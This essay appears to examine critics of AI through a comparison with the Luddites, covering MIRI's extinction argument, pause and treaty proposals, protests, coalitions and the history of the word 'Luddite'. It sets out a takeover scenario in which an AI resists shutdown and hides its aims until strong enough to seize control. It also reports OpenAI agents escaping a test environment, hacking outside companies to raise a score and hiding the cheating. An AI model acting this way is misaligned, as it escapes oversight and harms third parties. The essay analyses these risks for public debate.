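MIRI's argument starts from the leading AI companies' stated aim of building AI that can do anything a person can do. MIRI sees no reason for progress to stop there. In the board game Go, AI went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best. AI can also speed up AI research. By June 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

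The second step is that such an AI would pursue goals persistently, because finishing a long and difficult task requires finding ways around obstacles. MIRI's example is Stockfish, a chess program that changes its plans whenever an opponent blocks them. A much more capable AI would have reason to treat people as obstacles if they tried to switch it off or change its goal. Money, energy and computers would help it with almost any goal. The AI would not need feelings or a fear of death to behave this way.

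Third, nobody knows how to reliably give an AI the intended goal. Engineers run an automated process that adjusts billions of numbers until the system does what they reward, rather than writing its behavior line by line. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore call AI systems "grown, not crafted". An AI can learn to behave well in training without acquiring the goal its developers had in mind. MIRI compares this with the human taste for sugar and fat, which led our ancestors to nutritious food but now leads people to junk food.

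The last step in the argument is that a failure could be irreversible. Engineers usually make a technology safe by learning from accidents, but a superintelligence that wanted control could behave well until it was strong enough to take it. People might then die because the AI had other uses for the land and energy they depend on, or because it wanted to stop them from building a rival.

One hopeful reply draws on Ricardo's finding that someone who is better at everything can still gain by trading with someone weaker. MIRI answers that people did not keep trading with horses once they had cars. Ricardo's own example of a farmer who gains by replacing his laborers with horses, and giving the horses the laborers' food, supports MIRI's answer.

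People who accept this outline still disagree widely about the odds. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments do not act aggressively. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio for work that led to today's AI, has given figures from 10% to more than 50%. In 2023, Bengio put the chance of catastrophe at 20%. Fairly small disagreements about each step can produce gaps this large. If each of the four steps is 80% likely, given the ones before it, the chance of all four is 41%, but if each is 50% likely, the chance is 6%. To get above 90%, a person has to be more than 97% sure of every step.

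### Rules, pauses, treaties and bans

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a letter calling for a six-month halt to AI training. Silicon Valley ignored it, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025). Two months later the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. The statement, which TIME printed in full, did not call for a halt to any work.

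The institute's Statement on Superintelligence, of October 2025, asked for much more, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and strong public support for doing so. The signers include Hinton, Bengio, five Nobel laureates and Donald Trump's former aide Steve Bannon, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* put the total at over 50,000. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports a poll in which 64% of Americans agreed that superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, claimed that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have counted everyone outside the 5% who favored unregulated development,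 so 64% is the better figure.

Some critics would settle for safety rules. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) calls the recent misbehavior of AI agents a "warning shot." Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested an agency that could test the most advanced models and block a dangerous release, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Under such rules, companies could keep building more powerful systems as long as each one passed the tests.

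Others want an international body or treaty. In a September 2026 interview with AFP, Bengio said that humanity was "losing control" of AI and needed guardrails like those on nuclear arms (*'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio*, The Korea Times, 2026). *'We're creating alien beings'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Hinton joined 400 scientists the next month in calling for a global body to contain AI.

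*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents the most detailed plan, a draft treaty from MIRI that the United States and China would lead. The treaty would ban anyone from training a model with more than 10²⁴ calculations, a limit that several models existing in 2025 had exceeded. Inspectors would monitor any group of more than 16 advanced AI chips. Sixteen such chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. People could keep using existing AI.

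The treaty would also restrict research, because better methods would otherwise defeat the limit. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, after four years a company training at the legal limit could build a model that would have needed 81 times as much computing when the treaty began. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea and that governments could abuse the monitoring. They think the halt might have to last decades.

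| Demand | Example | What would stop | When it would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety rules | Amodei's proposed agency | The release of a model judged dangerous | When the model passes |
| Conditional pause | Stop the AI Race, a protest group | Work on more powerful models, if every major company agrees | Not specified in the demand |
| Prohibition with conditions | Statement on Superintelligence | Development of superintelligence | With scientific consensus and public support |
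| Treaty | MIRI's draft | Large training runs and related research, worldwide | When experts have a proven way to control superintelligence |
| Permanent ban | Stop AI, a protest group | Development of superintelligence | Never |

Senator Bernie Sanders has also proposed a permanent ban. The line between a permanent ban and a prohibition with conditions is less clear in practice than in the table. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher who signed the Statement, says the Statement is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. That is an odd description, since the text calls for a prohibition. The prohibition could be lifted, but the "broad scientific consensus" this requires could be a very long way off while some researchers put the risk above 90%.

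The conditional pause is meant to solve a different problem. A company that stops alone loses business to its rivals and may not make anyone safer, because the rivals carry on. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A company that promises to stop only if everyone else does gives up nothing until the others agree. But the promise does not protect it from rivals that promise to stop and then secretly continue, so a lasting pause would need something like the treaty's inspections.

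### The hunger strike and the march

In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, the founder of Stop AI, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. It lasted 30 days, according to Futurism. Business Insider's *The threat of 'superhuman' AI has sparked hunger strikes* (2025) reported that he inspired Michaël Trazzi, a 29-year-old former AI safety researcher from France, to stop eating outside Google DeepMind's office in London. Trazzi addressed his opening statement, *Hunger strike 2 this time in front of DeepMind*, to the company's employees as well as its managers and directors.

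Trazzi and another protester, Denys Sheremet, spent two and a half weeks there. They wanted Google to promise to stop releasing models if everyone else agreed to stop, but ended the protest for health reasons without getting that promise. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* reports that Trazzi still considers it a success. Four months later, a journalist at Davos asked DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, whether he would advocate a pause if every other company joined it. He said "I think so," but did not commit Google to anything.

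Trazzi then organized "Stop the AI Race", a march in San Francisco on March 21, 2026. About 200 people walked from Anthropic's office to the offices of OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Earlier AI safety protests in the United States had drawn about 25. In its announcement, Stop The AI Race (2026) demanded only that each chief executive publicly commit to pausing if every other major company did the same.

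The organizers chose that demand to appeal to people inside the companies. Trazzi told Understanding AI that their main goal was to reach Anthropic employees who had joined believing the company "would scale responsibly", rather than to hold the largest possible protest. A month earlier, according to the organizers, Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause if its AI became too dangerous.

The demand also attracted people who would have avoided a general protest against AI. Sloan (2026) says in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* that he would not have joined a July march if its message had been simply "AI BAD". But the marches have not kept growing. Torrez (2026) reports in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* that about two dozen people came when the group returned in September to ask San Francisco's mayor to enforce a pause in the city.

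Employees have been more willing to support a milder request. In July 2026, 1,224 people at leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to slow AI down. The letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. According to an early count reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signers made up about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. Soares complained that the letter was "softpedaling" the danger.

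It is hard to say how much the protests contributed. The letter appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had escaped from a test, and that disclosure probably persuaded more employees than a march did. The employers also hardly resisted the letter. Anthropic's chief executive signed it, and Axios reports that OpenAI helped shape its wording.

### A dispute that better pay would not settle

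The knitters stood to lose earnings, while their hosiers stood to gain. These critics think that AI could kill everyone, including the owners of the AI companies, so they try to persuade chief executives as well as fight them. A hosier could profit from cut-ups even though he understood that they hurt the knitters, but an executive who became convinced that superintelligence would kill him would have good reason to want it stopped.

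These critics' demands range from testing to a permanent ban, but most of them would accept superintelligence only if somebody could show that it was safe. Better pay or fairer ownership, such as a union running the company and sharing out the profits, would not answer their objection. MIRI says the result would be the same whether a company or an army built superintelligence, in a democracy or a dictatorship.

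Critics who fear superintelligence are closer to the croppers than to the knitters in that they want to be rid of a particular machine. But they expect superintelligence to stop doing what its owner wants, which no Luddite had to worry about. The croppers feared the shearing frame because it would do exactly what the mill owner wanted.

Few of them dislike technology in general. Several signers of the Statement said they wanted AI to help cure diseases, and MIRI's treaty exempts self-driving cars. Hinton and Bengio helped create the field, and Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build safer AI with CAN$300 million from the Canadian and German governments. Yudkowsky set out to build human-level AI before he decided that it could be deadly. Hinton has come nearest to rejecting the technology altogether. In November 2026 he said that people might have been better off never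 developing it, as reported in TechRadar's *‘It might be that we would have been better off’*.

These critics get most of their power from their scientific reputations and their access to politicians. Their appeal to employees is the closest they come to a union's leverage, because AI companies compete for skilled researchers. But the July letter did not threaten a strike, and staff who walked out of one company would help its rivals. The croppers' union was powerful until a machine could do their work, and the researchers' leverage may not last either. The letter says the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and a company that can do that no longer needs to fear its researchers leaving.

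### Is the danger speculative?

Critics of the book say it offers too little evidence for such an enormous claim. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* calls the argument "a daisy chain of thought experiments". Some people who know the AI safety debate well are also unconvinced. In *More Was Possible*, Collier finds the book less coherent than Yudkowsky and Soares's earlier work and full of "premises that aren't fully explained".

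The objection was stronger in 2025 than it is now. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a closed test environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two outside companies. They did it to get a better score on the test, and they tried to hide their cheating, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. In September 2026 Bengio told the UN Security Council that AI agents had done things "that would be crimes if committed by a human" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*).

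This is good evidence for the middle steps of the argument. The agents worked around obstacles, and their training had not made them follow instructions. It is much weaker evidence for the last step, because the agents were working toward a test score, and nothing in these accounts suggests that they were working toward lasting power. People also found out what had happened and responded, and OpenAI paused some of its training. A skeptic could reasonably call this a serious security failure of the kind that engineers learn from.

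MIRI replies that nobody can test the last step safely, because the first real test would come when an AI was already strong enough to take over. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to disprove. If a dangerous AI would behave well until it could take over, years of good behavior would not reassure MIRI much, while every incident would count as evidence for its theory. A better understanding of what happens inside AI systems could resolve the dispute, but researchers do not have it yet.

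Scher and colleagues argue that certainty is unnecessary, since no government would accept a 10% chance of extinction from anything else. But a halt has drawbacks too, and how long it should last depends heavily on the odds. Suppose superintelligence would otherwise save 30 million lives a year. A 10% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths, so a halt that removed the danger would be worth up to 27 years of delay. At 1%, it would be worth less than three. Counting future generations would justify a longer delay, but a halt that only partly worked would justify a shorter one. Some delay can therefore be justified despite considerable doubt, but decades of delay would require more confidence in the argument.

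### Is it hype?

Another objection is that talk of extinction advertises AI, because a product that could end the world must be very powerful. Some who make this objection also think such talk distracts from the harm AI does now. A related charge, which The Next Web reports without endorsing, is that leading companies want safety rules to keep out smaller competitors.

There is some evidence for this suspicion. The executives who signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk kept building more powerful models. Yudkowsky's warnings also drew some people into the industry, and Transformer's *Book Review* says they proved "not just alarming, but intoxicating". The July letter fits the suspicion too, since the companies could endorse it without giving anything up.

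Commercial self-interest poorly explains the stricter demands. A treaty that banned training above the level of 2025's models would wreck the main business of the leading companies and of their smaller competitors. Trazzi's hunger strike outside DeepMind gained him no customers. Bengio runs an AI organization, but it is a nonprofit, and he told the Security Council that companies admit to catastrophic risks while offering "no convincing technical solutions". A company's motive for giving a warning also does not show whether the warning is false. The attacks by OpenAI's agents on other companies were real, and OpenAI had little to gain from announcing them.

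## Which alliances form among AI's critics, and where they break

Some critics think AI companies exaggerate and others think AI could kill everyone, but both groups want to restrain the companies. In 2025 and 2026 they sometimes campaigned together, along with unions, parents, churches and residents who opposed data centers near their homes. The Luddites also relied on allies with other aims, but could not keep them.

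### The Luddites' allies

Some of the Luddites' most useful allies were small employers. Hobsbawm points out that nobody in Nottinghamshire denounced a Luddite, although many small masters must have known who had broken their frames. He argues that small masters wanted a society of modest property owners and comfortable wage earners, and feared growth that could bankrupt them. Merchants and woolen manufacturers in Rossendale, Lancashire, passed resolutions against power looms some years before workers smashed them.

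In Yorkshire, small master dressers would have gained if everyone had given up shearing frames, but the croppers could not make the large mills give them up. Fear may also have made some small masters look friendlier than they were. The Luddites smashed James Brook of Honley's new shearing frame even though he had already dismantled it.

Neighbors mainly wanted to protect local livelihoods, and they helped the Luddites by staying silent. The *Leeds Mercury* called their approval the "strength and life's blood" of the movement. Randall finds that neighbors in all three regions kept silent until the authorities turned to mass arrests, spies and harsh interrogations, which made loyalty much more dangerous.

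Three campaigns overlapped in Lancashire in April 1812. Food rioters wanted cheaper provisions, reformers wanted a different government, and weavers wanted manufacturers to stop using power looms. Early that month, Manchester Tories called a meeting at the Exchange to congratulate the Prince Regent on keeping his ministers. Radicals gathered to oppose it and wrecked the furniture, and some of the crowd went on to attack a mill that supposedly contained hated machinery. Later in April, miners with picks and muskets joined a second attack on Burton's mill at Middleton. The crowd failed to get in but destroyed Burton's house, and the firm soon announced that it would stop running its looms.

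The extra numbers helped, but no single settlement would have satisfied everyone. A good harvest could have satisfied miners rioting over food, and a new government might have pleased reformers, but neither would have removed any looms. Troops and arrests broke up the crowds before anyone could test this.

Recruiting outsiders also exposed the movement to spies. Croppers could check a newcomer by asking him to finish a piece of cloth, and Randall reports that spies failed to infiltrate groups made up only of croppers. But in July 1812, John Baines, a hatter and veteran radical, swore in a spy named McDonald at a Halifax inn.

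### One building, many objections

AI's critics have united most easily against individual data centers. On September 23, 2025, hundreds of people came to a planning meeting in Howell Township, Michigan, which has about 8,000 residents, to oppose a billion-dollar data center, reportedly for Meta. More than a hundred of them spoke against it, and the meeting lasted until after 2 a.m. One organizer told a local newspaper that the opponents ranged from goths with nose rings to grandmothers with walkers. The township imposed a six-month moratorium in November, and the developer later withdrew.

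Critics could oppose the same data center without agreeing about AI. One could worry about farmland, another about electricity bills and a third about superintelligence, and all three could ask the same commission to refuse the permit. In 2025, developers canceled more than 25 data center projects, representing over $50 billion in spending, after local opposition, according to figures from the news outlet Heatmap reported by Understanding AI. Developers eventually canceled 40% of the projects that met local opposition.

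A canceled project does not necessarily mean less AI, because the developer can build somewhere else. After one company gave up on a data center in Matthews, North Carolina, it proposed a similar one about a hundred miles away in Stokes County. Heatmap's figures don't show how much of the $50 billion moved like this. The move hardly matters to the residents of Matthews, who got what they wanted, but for someone who fears superintelligence, a data center in Stokes County is just as bad.

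The allies also disagree about the facts. Water use is the most common reason for local opposition in press accounts, and almost two-thirds of the speakers at Howell mentioned it. Some AI safety advocates think the water problem is greatly exaggerated, and Understanding AI agrees, because factories and farms use far more water. The complaint about electricity is better founded, since utilities sometimes pass the cost of new power lines and plants on to all their customers. A safety advocate who joins a local campaign may therefore have to support a claim about water that she thinks is wrong.

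### The national moratorium

The environmental group Food & Water Watch called for a nationwide halt to data center construction in October 2025. Its policy director, Mitch Jones, says in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Sanders pitches bill to block data centers* that most people dismissed the idea "out of hand". By December, more than 200 groups had signed a letter to Congress supporting a halt. Senator Bernie Sanders was the first member of Congress to back one, and on March 25, 2026, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill.

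The bill would stop construction of data centers until Congress passed laws to limit their environmental damage, keep them from raising utility bills, prevent AI from displacing workers, and share the companies' wealth with the public. It would also ban exports of AI chips to countries without similar protections, according to Noor's *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*. The export ban partly answers the objection that companies would build abroad instead. Each group of critics could find something it wanted in the bill, though none would get everything.

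| Group | What a halt would offer | What it would leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| Nearby residents | No construction next door | Data centers already running |
| Labor critics | Pressure on Congress to protect jobs | Software that employers already use |
| AI ethics critics | Time to write rules, and a check on the largest companies | Harm from existing systems |
| Catastrophic-risk critics | Slower growth in computing power | More capable models trained in existing data centers |

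The alliance first broke over construction jobs. At the June 2026 AFL-CIO convention, which condemned "bossware" and digital replicas, union leaders made clear to Axios that they did not support the moratorium. The building trades expect data centers to give their members well-paid work. Chrissy Lynch, president of the Massachusetts AFL-CIO, argued that "we can build data centers responsibly" and that hospitals and universities need them.

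The leaders had a difficult choice, because the same federation represents nurses who fear AI and electricians who can earn a living wiring data centers. Electricians would lose work as soon as the moratorium began, while nurses would benefit only if Congress later passed a good law. The bill's long list of conditions made this worse, because each condition that attracted another ally was another law Congress had to pass before construction could resume.

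Rahm Emanuel, a former mayor of Chicago, raised a related objection in Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*, asking how the government would use the time: "A pause is fine — but then what?" The bill's sponsors could reply that they had listed the laws they wanted, but its critics could fairly say that naming a goal, such as preventing job displacement, is much easier than writing a law that achieves it.

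The bill had almost no chance in a Republican Congress, but the idea spread quickly at lower levels of government. New York passed a one-year moratorium on the largest data centers. By August, the Republican candidate for senator in Michigan and the Democratic candidate for governor of Ohio both supported some kind of halt, and in a Fox News poll 70% of voters opposed an AI data center in their own community. That figure measures opposition to having a data center nearby more than opposition to AI itself. Many of the same voters might accept a data center two counties away or use a chatbot that runs there.

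### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

People who would never agree on a bill can still unite against a shared opponent. On March 4, 2026, the Future of Life Institute, which had organized the Statement on Superintelligence, announced *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Its 33 principles came out of several workshops and a final meeting in New Orleans, according to *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026). The preamble condemns AI companies for a "race to replace" people as workers, caregivers and companions.

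The Declaration's broad list of signers includes the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers, Progressive Democrats of America, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck signed, and so did Ralph Nader and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. Yoshua Bengio was among the scientists who signed. The AFL-CIO's Tech Institute endorsed the Declaration, but the federation is not on the list of organizations.

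Signing required little compromise from these people, because most of the principles leave the hard decisions for later. The Declaration states that the benefits of AI "should be shared broadly" but does not specify whether through wages, taxes or public ownership. A union and a conservative think tank can both accept that sentence and still disagree about what the law should be. One signer, the Project Liberty Institute, added a note that some provisions on liability and competition would need more work before they could become policy.

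A few principles are more specific. One repeats the earlier Statement's conditional ban on superintelligence almost word for word. Others would require safety tests before companies release chatbots and criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm. In the coalition's own poll of 1,004 likely voters, 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until someone proved it safe, and slightly more wanted AI companies held legally responsible and children protected.

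The places where the coalition might break are easier to see in what the 33 principles omit. None mentions data centers, collective bargaining, racial or sexual discrimination, facial recognition, or the people who label data and moderate violent videos. Some AI ethics critics could still support the principles, and Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded the AI Now Institute and now runs the Signal Foundation, did. But most of the problems that Timnit Gebru and Joan Kinyua describe are missing. Perhaps the drafters thought general principles on accountability covered them. A principle on racial bias might also have driven away some conservative signers.

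### The quarrel between ethics and safety

AI ethics critics have long complained that talk of extinction distracts from the people AI already harms. The journal *Nature* sided with them in a 2023 editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, that urged readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Gebru also objected to the influence of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has supported much of the work on extinction risk. Some safety researchers complain, in turn, that demands for "justice" or "inclusivity" are too vague for engineers to build into a system.

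The two camps do mostly work apart. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used keywords to sort 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 into safety, ethics or a mixture, then looked at who had co-written them. About 83% of collaborations stayed within one camp, compared with about 50% if the specialists in their sample had chosen partners at random.

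Roytburg and Miller also argue that contact between the camps depends on a few unusually well-connected people. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88% of the shortest chains of co-authors that link safety to ethics. But the figure was still 86% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, so a small number of prolific authors hold this network together whatever they work on. A better sign of separation is that only 17% of safety and ethics researchers could reach each other through five or fewer links, compared with 21.5% under random labels, a real but fairly modest gap.

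Just over half of the authors with at least two papers used terms from both fields, so the camps are not isolated from each other. Co-authorship data also leave out people who read and learn from the other side's work. The study is good evidence that the two groups seldom write papers together, but it can't show that their quarrel is the reason, because they may have trained in different departments and applied to different funders.

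It is easier to test whether talk of extinction distracts the public from AI's present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. All participants then rated a range of risks.

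The headlines about extinction made people somewhat more likely to think AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in two of the experiments. They did not consistently reduce concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. The only hint that they distracted people from present harms came in the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the large number of tests, and it did not reappear in the larger third experiment. In every group, people thought present harms were more likely than extinction.

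This is strong evidence against the idea that an ordinary reader has a fixed amount of worry to divide. It is little help in predicting what a legislator with time for one AI bill this year, or a foundation with one budget, will do, and *Nature*'s editors and many ethics critics were at least as concerned about them as about ordinary readers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that the experiments don't establish what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

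Even there, the complaint needs better evidence. One common version is that talk of extinction attracts investment and so makes present harms worse. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2025) offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT's success caused the rush of investment, which then caused more people to worry about extinction. The paper also questions whether more investment would necessarily take attention away from the harm AI does today.

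The Declaration perhaps illustrates what the ethics critics fear better than anything in these experiments. Catastrophic-risk critics helped organize a very broad coalition, and superintelligence got its own principle while discrimination did not. But this does not show that discrimination would have received more attention if nobody had mentioned superintelligence, because the coalition might not have existed at all.

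### Marching together, voting apart

The actors' union SAG-AFTRA gave an early sign that labor and safety groups could cooperate when it endorsed SB 1047 in 2024. The California bill, by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. It did not address actors' pay or digital replicas, but supporting it posed little risk to its members' income, because actors don't earn a living by training large models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

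A London protest on February 28, 2026, organized jointly by Pause AI, which campaigns against extinction risk, and a left-leaning group called Pull the Plug, went less smoothly. Phil Hazelden, a programmer who came because he fears extinction, found most of the speeches "frankly dumb". He thought they expressed a general left-wing dislike of big technology companies, which he did not want to support. He accepted that groups with deep disagreements could ally on a common interest, but did not feel that the other side was cooperating with him. This is one man's impression, and someone from Pull the Plug might have had similar complaints about speeches on superintelligence.

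The underlying disagreement is about how powerful AI is. Many people on the left think the companies exaggerate its progress to impress investors and frighten workers, while safety advocates are alarmed by how rapidly it is progressing. Brian Merchant told Understanding AI that Sanders's warnings about human survival were "alienating among certain people on the labor left". This argument may become easier to settle as AI improves, but people who accept that AI is powerful can still disagree about whether it will escape control.

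The two sides have sometimes opposed each other in elections. A political committee led by the AI safety advocate Brad Carson supported Representative Valerie Foushee in a North Carolina primary in March, while Sanders endorsed her challenger, Nida Allam. Foushee narrowly won. In San Francisco, Wiener ran for Congress against Saikat Chakrabarti, Ocasio-Cortez's former chief of staff. Anthropic has also given $20 million to another group that Carson runs, which gives union activists who think AI companies are the problem another reason to be wary of that group as an ally.

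Sanders moved closer to the safety advocates on September 23, when he and Representative Greg Casar presented a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence. The ban would cover any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also pause work on the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, and companies would then need the department's approval before deploying such systems. Some violators could go to prison for up to 20 years (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*).

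Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Sanders had attended a conference on AI alongside Bannon a week before presenting the bill, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

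Sanders has also proposed sharing the profits of AI, which fits awkwardly with stopping it. In June he introduced a bill for a public wealth fund, paid for by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. If the fund kept that stock, the public would profit when the companies grew and lose money when the government restricted them. A retired nurse who depended on the fund's payments might have a reason to oppose a pause. The two policies can coexist if the companies earn enough from the AI that the law allows, but people who want a share of AI's wealth will not always vote with those who want to halt its development.

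### After the midterms

AI companies and their opponents spent heavily on the November 2026 elections. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and other wealthy executives backed a committee that campaigned against supporters of strict regulation. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, the law firm WilmerHale says candidates of both parties campaigned on lost jobs, utility bills and children's use of chatbots, and it expects AI to lead the new Congress's agenda.

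The result does not show that people were voting against AI. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* concluded that the issue did not seem to decide many races outside some local contests and ballot measures. The industry's campaign groups did badly and those favoring safety did well, but Democrats won almost everywhere that year, so it is hard to know how much either affected the results.

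The new majority takes office in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, so Sanders and his colleagues will have to reintroduce both the moratorium and the superintelligence ban. They will have friendlier committee chairs, but President Trump, who has resisted calls for more oversight of AI, can still veto the bills. Few leading Democrats have backed the stronger demands either. When Axios asked nearly twenty possible presidential candidates in August about Sanders's call to halt the technology, none supported it.

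### Which alliances may last

An alliance is likely to be temporary if one partner can get what it wants and leave. Most residents who fight a data center have no further dispute once the project is canceled, but the safety advocates who helped them still do. Sanders and Bannon can both oppose data centers for as long as voters dislike them, but would have trouble agreeing on what laws should come next. A ban on superintelligence may hold together a wider group, because a developer cannot satisfy some of the ban's supporters by moving a project to another county.

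Labor and AI ethics critics have the best chance of a lasting alliance. At the AFL-CIO convention, union leaders attacked discriminatory algorithms and the harvesting of personal data as well as threats to jobs. A warehouse worker whose employer tracks her all day has both labor and privacy complaints, and a law limiting that surveillance would address both. The two groups can support such a law without agreeing on whether superintelligence is possible. They could still split over AI that hurts workers but helps customers, such as cheap translation.

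Catastrophic-risk critics could join other AI critics in supporting rules for testing, disclosure and legal liability. A company that had to test its models and pay for the damage they caused would have more reason to prevent both biased hiring decisions and escaped AI agents. SAG-AFTRA has supported safety campaigns twice in two years, which suggests that such cooperation can survive a defeat. Extending that cooperation to a long halt in AI development would be much harder, because some workers already depend on the industry for their pay. The building trades probably won't join any alliance that wants to stop construction unless somebody can offer their members other work.

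## What the word "Luddite" does in policy debate

Politicians who want to restrain AI often say that they are not Luddites. In May 2026 Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut told Wesleyan University's graduates that technology companies were selling them efficiency, not happiness, then added, "I'm not a Luddite." Andi Zeisler complained in Salon that his disclaimer showed how well a long smear campaign had worked. Whether or not a smear campaign was responsible, the meaning Murphy wanted to avoid took more than a century to develop.

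### How the meaning changed

Binfield says in NPR's *Get with the times — here's what a 'Luddite' means today* that the machine-breakers either called themselves Luddites or meant the word as praise, and that the authorities then took it over. Byron still used it admiringly in 1816. Nichols, in *As AI Breathes Down Our Necks, It's Time for a Luddite Renaissance*, quotes his song comparing the Luddites with the American revolutionaries, with the line "down with all kings but King Ludd".

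Brian Merchant argues in *Before AI skeptics, Luddites raged against the machine … literally* (DJangi, 2025) that the state tried to make the Luddites look foolish and had influence over many newspapers, and that the derogatory meaning stuck because the Luddites lost. This helps explain why people despised the Luddites, but not why the name spread to people who had never broken anything. Nineteenth-century writers generally used it only for the machine-breakers, as Marx did in 1867 and Frank Peel in his Yorkshire history of 1880.

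By the middle of the twentieth century, the word could describe an attitude. The English novelist and scientist C. P. Snow said in his 1959 lecture *The Two Cultures* that literary intellectuals were "natural Luddites", because they had never tried to understand the industrial revolution, let alone accept it. Unlike the croppers, these intellectuals had no trade to lose. Snow's complaint was partly moral, since he thought industry was the only hope of the poor and that it was easy for comfortable writers to look down on it.

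The novelist Thomas Pynchon answered him in a 1984 essay for *The New York Times Book Review*, "Is It O.K. to Be a Luddite?" He pointed out that the stocking frame was more than two centuries old when the Luddites attacked it, so they could hardly have been panicking over a new machine. He thought people had always both loved and hated machines. He also predicted that the next great challenge would come when research in artificial intelligence, molecular biology and robotics converged.

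Some activists embraced the broader meaning. The psychologist Chellis Glendinning published notes toward a "neo-Luddite manifesto" in 1990, in which she denied being against technology but proposed dismantling several kinds, including television and computers. Kirkpatrick Sale smashed a computer on a New York stage in 1995. That September, *The Washington Post* printed the manifesto of Ted Kaczynski, who had killed three people with bombs in a campaign against industrial society. Commentators called him a neo-Luddite too, so critics of technology who used the name afterward had to explain how they differed from him.

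### Why delay deserves criticism

People who use "Luddite" as a criticism make a serious argument that delaying technology harms people. The victims are easy to overlook, because a patient who dies before anyone develops a drug never learns that it would have saved him.

Nuclear power is a good example. Campaigners who wanted Germany's nuclear plants closed meant to protect the public. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, Germany closed much of its nuclear capacity and burned more coal instead. In a 2019 working paper, the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year.

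The investor Marc Andreessen applied this reasoning to AI in his 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto". He wrote that any slowing of AI would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, and he called this "a form of murder". Delay can also do more ordinary harm. Jay, Maine, lost its mill in 2023 and had approved a data center on the site. According to Clark, Halsey and Alvarez (2026), in *Data Centers Are Spooking Americans*, Governor Janet Mills vetoed the state's 18-month moratorium because it made no exception for Jay.

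The argument only works if the technology is as useful as its supporters say and the objection to it is mistaken. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, held up approval of the sedative thalidomide because she wanted better evidence that it was safe. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. Before anyone knew about the birth defects, its manufacturer had as much reason to call her a Luddite as anyone had to call the German campaigners Luddites.

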